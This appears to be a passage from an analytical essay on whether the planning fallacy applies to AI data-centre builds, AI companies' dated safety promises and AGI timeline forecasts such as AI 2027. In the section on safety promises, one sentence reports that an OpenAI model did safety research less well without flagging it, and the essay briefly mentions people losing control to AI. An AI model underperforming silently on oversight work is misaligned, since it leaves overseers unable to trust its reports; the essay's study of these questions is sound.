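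Whether the first two buildings were late depends on what Crusoe promised, which was to energise them. It claims to have done so within a year, and this fits with the first computers beginning to arrive in June 2025. One building was not full of working computers until three months after the end of June, and the other not until six months after.

The date for the other six also changed. By March 2026, Crusoe expected to complete them by the end of the year, and its announcement did not mention the earlier date (Crusoe, 2026). A November finish would be about four months late against the 2025 plan but early against the 2026 one. Researchers who study railways also disagree about which baseline to use.

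Epoch AI, an independent tracker, was too optimistic as well. On 17 April 2026, it reported that 0.6 GW of Abilene's planned 1.2 GW was running and that the rest would follow by the third quarter. Five days later, after a post by Oracle, it cut its estimate of running capacity to about 0.3 GW and moved its date for the last two buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog*.

A smaller project in New Jersey had a proportionally longer delay. The developer DataOne, which had never built a data centre in the United States, planned to deliver the first 50 MW of a site for the neocloud Nebius in four months. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that it took 10 or 11 months, an overrun ratio of about 2.6. Suppliers delivered equipment late, and then installing the power and cooling took much longer than building the shell. In March 2025, DataOne had publicly set a looser target of 50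 MW by September, which gives a ratio of about 1.75. SemiAnalysis still considers the build very fast by industry standards.

Some delays could be much longer. Oracle expects to start delivering a Stargate campus in New Mexico in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues forecast 2029, because the site depends on a gas pipeline that regulators have not approved. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026) reports that Oracle warned its partners in September that power might arrive late, but did not change its delivery date. If SemiAnalysis's 2029 forecast is right, the lack of this one pipeline will roughly double the time from contract to first delivery.

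### Fast and late

AI data centres can go up very quickly. Elon Musk's company xAI said it built its Colossus supercomputer in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, although it started with an existing factory building. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the largest sites at under two years from empty land to operation, and Abilene's first building took about 16 months. But a company that promises to build in four months could take more than twice that long and still be the fastest builder in its industry.

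Construction may also be getting faster once projects break ground. SynMax examined 138 projects scheduled to open in 2025 and found that the median building time was five months shorter than in planners' older models. Large sites took no longer than small ones. Building faster than those models does not show that builders met their own dates. SynMax also left extreme delays out of its median, and these matter most if delays have a fat tail.

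Data centres are growing so quickly that older projects are a less reliable guide. According to Epoch AI, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so few finished projects are as large as the ones now under construction. A forecaster could start from Goldman Sachs' 72% and lower it for a new developer or a site without power. The public figures mostly give the share of projects that open late, not the distribution of delays, so they are not enough to calculate a proper uplift as used in reference class forecasting.

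### Promises about safety

AI companies have made far fewer dated promises about safety, and the ones they missed went wrong in different ways. In the simplest case, xAI published a draft of its policy for managing its models' risks in February 2025 and said a revised version would follow within three months. It published the revision in August, taking about twice as long as promised. Anyone could check whether the revision had appeared, which is not true of most safety research.

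In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

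The team had lasted ten of its planned 48 months. The project has no actual completion date, so it has no overrun ratio. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere kept working on the problem, including Leike, who moved to Anthropic to do so. The original four-year deadline is July 2027, and someone else could still meet it.

Part of the 2023 plan was to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced goals for research in general: an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The March 2028 date is eight months after the 2023 plan's deadline. That gap does not measure a delay, because the goal also changed, and an AI that speeds up all research does not necessarily make AI safer.

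September 2026 has passed, and it is hard to judge from outside whether OpenAI met the first goal because Altman's announcement gave no test for it. One reader might count an AI that runs experiments designed by a researcher as an intern, while another would expect it to choose some of the experiments itself. Altman also said OpenAI might fail completely, so he did not present the dates as a confident forecast.

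In an April 2025 essay on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gave both a goal and a forecast. The goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He also wrote that he would bet on it becoming a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The two outcomes differ slightly, but treating 2027 as his prediction makes him look more optimistic than he was. The students who missed their own predictions but still met their deadlines show how much it can matter which date is used.

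Amodei's goal is not clearly overdue, since "by 2027" could mean the start or end of that year. Even after the deadline, it will be difficult to judge whether the goal was met. To know that a method detects most of a model's problems, researchers need to know how many problems the model has, including those nobody has found. They can plant faults in a model and count how many the method catches, but natural faults may be harder to detect.

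### A weak reference class

These cases are too few to give a useful base rate. Only xAI's document and OpenAI's team have clear outcomes, and neither plan went as promised. But even if 78% of such plans succeeded on time, two plans picked at random would both fail about 5% of the time. These two are not a random sample either, because people remember and write about broken promises more than kept ones.

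The larger difficulty is that research may never succeed. Builders know that a data centre can be finished, but nobody yet knows whether people can solve the core problems of superalignment. The chance of success by a deadline is therefore the chance of ever succeeding multiplied by the chance of being on time if the research succeeds. If these were 50% and 40%, for illustration, the chance of success by the deadline would be 20%. Extending the deadline raises only the second figure, so even unlimited time would raise the overall chance to only 50%.

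The curriculum expert's answer had the same two parts, but he knew of comparable teams. For alignment, a forecaster could use other fields of research or large software projects as a comparison, but it is unclear which are similar enough, and their overruns provide little information about problems that nobody solved. Kahneman and Tversky's example of a cure for leukaemia is more similar to alignment than any railway project is.

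Even so, a company's target date is weak evidence of when its safety research will be ready. Anyone planning to release a more capable model once that research is done would do better to wait for the result than for the date, especially if AI progress is delayed less than the research. Waiting for the result matters even more when the plan relies on AI to do the safety research, because OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done some of this work less well without flagging this.

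## Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, best given as probabilities over a range of dates. Many timelines are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as people. Usually nobody has promised to build AGI by the forecast date, and many forecasters do not work for the companies trying to build it.

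People still cite the planning fallacy as a reason to expect AGI later than forecasters say. One example is a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI takes over all programming at a leading AI company around the start of 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied the same month in *Thoughts on AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's group had written the scenario by repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step, and Harms argued that anyone who has renovated a building or run a software project knows how unrealistic the result can be. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* quotes Sutskever making a related point in 2023, that "optimistic people who are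 working on the technology tend to underestimate the time".

Neither of them set out a complete argument. A reconstruction might run like this:

1. Advanced AI will be the product of projects.
2. Forecasters imagine those projects going smoothly.
3. Forecasts made in that way have usually come true late.
4. Forecasters should therefore move their dates later.

Harms himself moved the dates only a little. He thought people were most likely to lose control to AI in 2028 rather than late 2027.

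### A field is not one project

Several companies are running projects to build AGI, and AGI arrives when the first one succeeds. Suppose five independent teams each have a 30% chance of finishing by a certain year. The chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so there is about an 83% chance that at least one finishes by then. In this example, an observer should expect AGI by that year even though each team will probably miss it.

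Real teams are not independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a chip shortage that would make all five teams late, and each team's overall chance of being on time is still 30%. Each team then has a 60% chance of being on time if there is no shortage, and the chance that at least one is on time is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵), or about 49%. If the teams' delays always coincided, that chance would be 30%.

Harms points out that the leading AI companies hire each other's researchers, read each other's papers and hear each other's gossip. They also depend on the same chip supply. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) expects that by 2030 the AI industry will be using so much of the world's chip and memory production that it can no longer grow quickly by taking supplies from phones and games.

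In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain has a lead of three to nine months over its rivals. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged the real lead among the top American companies to be zero to two months. If the companies stay that close, having several of them probably brings AGI forward by months rather than years. The arithmetic in the five-team example is correct, but the example exaggerates how much competition protects a forecast from delay.

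In the 1994 experiments, students who forecast when somebody else would finish a tutorial were too pessimistic, so the planning fallacy applies more directly to companies forecasting their own work than to outsiders. Anthropic, for example, predicted AGI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecast that this prediction would be clearly wrong by the middle of that year.

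### Smooth scenarios and measured trends

A scenario resembles a plan because each event depends on earlier ones and nothing serious interrupts the sequence. Harms called *AI 2027* "unrealistically smooth", since it has no unexpected war, scandal or tariff on chips. But adding any particular interruption would have made the story less likely, because each one is improbable.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, explained on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-writers chose what seemed most likely on the large questions and then filled in details they considered unlikely. He recalled giving the specific goals that their fictional AI develops a chance of perhaps 10–20%.

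The most likely year for AGI can also be much earlier than the median, the date by which it has a 50% chance of arriving. Interruptions can delay AI by more than lucky breakthroughs can speed it up, so the range of plausible dates extends further after the most likely year than before it. When Harms wrote, the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold both showed AGI as most likely around the end of 2027, with a median in 2031. Anyone who believed those figures and set a story in the most likely year should have expected the real events to happen later than in the story, even without any planning fallacy. In *Comments on AI 2027*, a critic called the title "AI 2027" odd because the group's forecasters gave medians of 2028, 2030 or 2033 for AI that outperforms human programmers.

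Step-by-step scenarios don't always predict events too early, either. Kokotajlo wrote one in 2021 about the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as close to a slightly garbled history of what then happened, although Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, worked on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo.

Many forecasters extrapolate trends. The research organisation METR measures AI models by the length of the programming tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human professional needs. According to Wiblin, this length doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled every four months since. That rate already reflects the time companies lost to failed experiments and late chips, so multiplying the remaining time by a typical overrun ratio would count those delays twice.

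A trend only includes the kinds of delay that happened while people were measuring it, so it leaves out a future chip limit or a strict new law. Forecasters also have to decide what level the trend must reach. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo reduced the task length he thought necessary for an "automated coder" from three years to one. An automated coder is AI that a company would rather keep for programming than its human software engineers. If task length doubles every four months, this reduction brings the date forward by about six months.

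The group later added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI currently makes them u times as fast, the extra speed u − 1 doubles every d months, and an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of U, then the remaining time is

d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated u = 2, d = 5 and U = 20, which gives a forecast of 21 months, or about May 2028. Changing today's speed-up (u) to 1.2, the top of the range METR found in one study, lengthens the forecast to 33 months, about as much as applying the thesis students' overrun ratio would. Changing it to 4, the average Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, shortens the forecast to 13 months.

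### Forecasts that came true late and early

In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years for a computer to beat the champion, an overrun ratio of 4. Early AI forecasts were often too optimistic, but past forecasts of AGI can't show whether forecasters generally are. AGI has not arrived, so every forecast whose date has passed was too early, and no forecast can turn out too late until AGI exists.

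Forecasts over shorter periods can miss in either direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 421 people's predictions with results at the end of 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so one might expect them to overestimate progress.

| What they forecast | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
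|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixes to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

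The median forecast was too high for SWE-bench, too low for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, and about right for the other two. These results cover only one year, and high benchmark scores do not guarantee that AI can do a whole job. Still, the results give no reason to move every forecast arrival date later.

Progress in 2026 surprised people in both directions too. Wiblin says that useful AI agents arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed, and that the year's evidence shortened his AGI timeline by about a year. But AI was still poor at messy practical work. An AI that managed a café in Stockholm ran its bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. An OpenAI model disproved a well-known geometry conjecture in May, but in July Wiblin was still a little surprised that AI had not achieved more in mathematics. By the end of November, AI had solved some of the field's most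 famous open problems.

Some predictions are wrong for reasons other than lateness. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the main predictions in a 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, four as undecided and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. That corresponds to an overrun ratio of 1/0.65, meaning that progress was taking about 1.5 times as long as predicted. They had predicted a SWE-bench score of 85% by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about six months after the scenario came out, instead of the predicted two. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18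 billion.

The 65% figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo, who were grading their own work, combined their 15 numerical predictions. A plain average gives 75%, because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. They instead gave each category equal weight because they considered computing power less informative about AI's abilities.

The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts again in August 2026 and put progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, an overrun ratio of 1.1 to 1.4. At 75%, AI would automate coding in mid-2027, later than in the scenario but well before 2030, Lifland's median when the group published the scenario.

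The group's own forecasts moved to later dates during 2025 and then to earlier dates in 2026. The table combines the history in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) with the shift of about 1.5 years that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April 2026. It shows median dates for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, although some older forecasts used looser definitions.

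| When they forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In 2025 Lifland moved his date later, partly because he found errors in the group's model and partly because a METR trial had found that AI tools slowed programmers down. In April 2026 both men moved their dates earlier, after METR's newer measurements showed faster growth.

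In November 2020, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would pass a point of no return by 2030, about ten years ahead. By January 2026, his median for AGI was the end of 2030, five years ahead. In a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one commenter suspected technology executives of updating their predictions so that the breakthrough always stays the same distance away, but Kokotajlo's record does not fit that pattern.

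Lifland has twice deliberately lengthened his timeline. In 2021 he reasoned that people interested in AI safety tend to expect AGI too soon, and his median was 2060. A year later he wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks, and he moved his median to 2050. In April 2025, two versions of the group's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for AI that outperforms human programmers. Lifland chose 2030 in case the model was wrong or had left something out. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth, though this could not yet be confirmed because the milestone had not arrived.

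Unknown problems can also make a model's forecasts too late. In January 2026 Lifland put the automated coder about 1.5 years later than the group's new model did, but put AGI about 1.5 years earlier because the model left out how AI might speed up chip research and the wider economy. Both adjustments rest on specific doubts about one model, whereas a general rule that projects run late would have moved both dates later.

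Since August 2026 the group's dates have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast of when AGI will actually arrive therefore needs extra time for laws and other deliberate slowdowns. These are a good reason to expect later dates, but we can't estimate how much later from delays to theses and railways.

### Which past cases count?

A forecaster who wants a base rate for AGI needs a reference class, and there is no obvious one. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, described how people picked different classes and reached opposite conclusions, a contest he called "reference class tennis". One blogger compared belief in an AI-driven transformation to earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. The economist Robin Hanson compared AI to the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Each had brought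 faster growth, and he extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said he could equally choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design as the reference class, and almost any forecast of gradual change would then look too cautious.

He accepted that base rates work for homework, because a student's past assignments resemble each other about as much as they resemble the next one. Forecasting the next one is like drawing another ball from the same barrel. In 2021 he made this a rule, saying that a forecaster is only making an analogy if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from each other. Under this rule, planners can use older railways to forecast a new one, but using railways to forecast AGI is only an analogy, because railways have far more in common with each other than with AGI.

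Kokotajlo argued in the same year that people should stop using the terms "inside view" and "outside view". He had heard people use "outside view" for reference class forecasting, extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and distrusting strange ideas. One of his examples was a forecaster who feels that things take longer than people expect and doubles a timeline without looking for data. Kokotajlo called this bias correction by intuition, and thought it unfairly benefited from the reputation of reference class forecasting. The planning-fallacy argument about AGI usually takes this form, because nobody has a record of overruns in comparable cases from which to calculate the correction.

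Hanson gave the best defence of base rates in his comments on the 2010 post. He saw the two views as ends of a continuum and suggested judging any way of describing a problem by its past reliability. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes, using concepts such as intelligence and self-improvement, so Hanson asked how well those concepts had worked for others. Showing that a reference class is poor does not make the alternative better. By Hanson's standard, short-term extrapolation of measured AI trends is the best-supported method, because people have at least begun to check its results, but nobody has yet tested it on the arrival of AGI.

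### Whether safety research slips more

Suppose a safety project and an AI development project are each planned to take four years. If the safety project overruns by the thesis study's ratio of 1.64, it will take about 6.6 years. If the development project runs at 75% of its planned pace, it will take about 5.3 years. Both would finish late, but the advanced AI would arrive more than a year before the safety research was ready. These figures are only illustrative.

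If the AI project and the safety project were due at the same time and had the same overrun ratio, they would finish together, however large the ratio. Which finished first would depend on how late each was relative to the other, so a general tendency for projects to run late does not show that there will be enough time for safety research. A head start would help, since a safety project due after three years would take 4.9 years at the same ratio and finish about five months before the AI.

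There is little evidence about whether AI development or safety research slips more, but there are reasons to worry that safety research will. Advanced AI arrives when the first of several companies builds it, while a safety method helps only if that company has it and uses it. Wiblin also notes that AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer. That favours programming over safety research, where even people may struggle to tell whether a method has worked. If AI does more of the research, it may therefore speed up AI development more than safety.

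Late data centres and chip shortages may slow AI development more than they slow safety work that needs little computing power. Companies and governments could also delay advanced AI on purpose. Wiblin says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all said they want to be able to pause together if the evidence warrants it.
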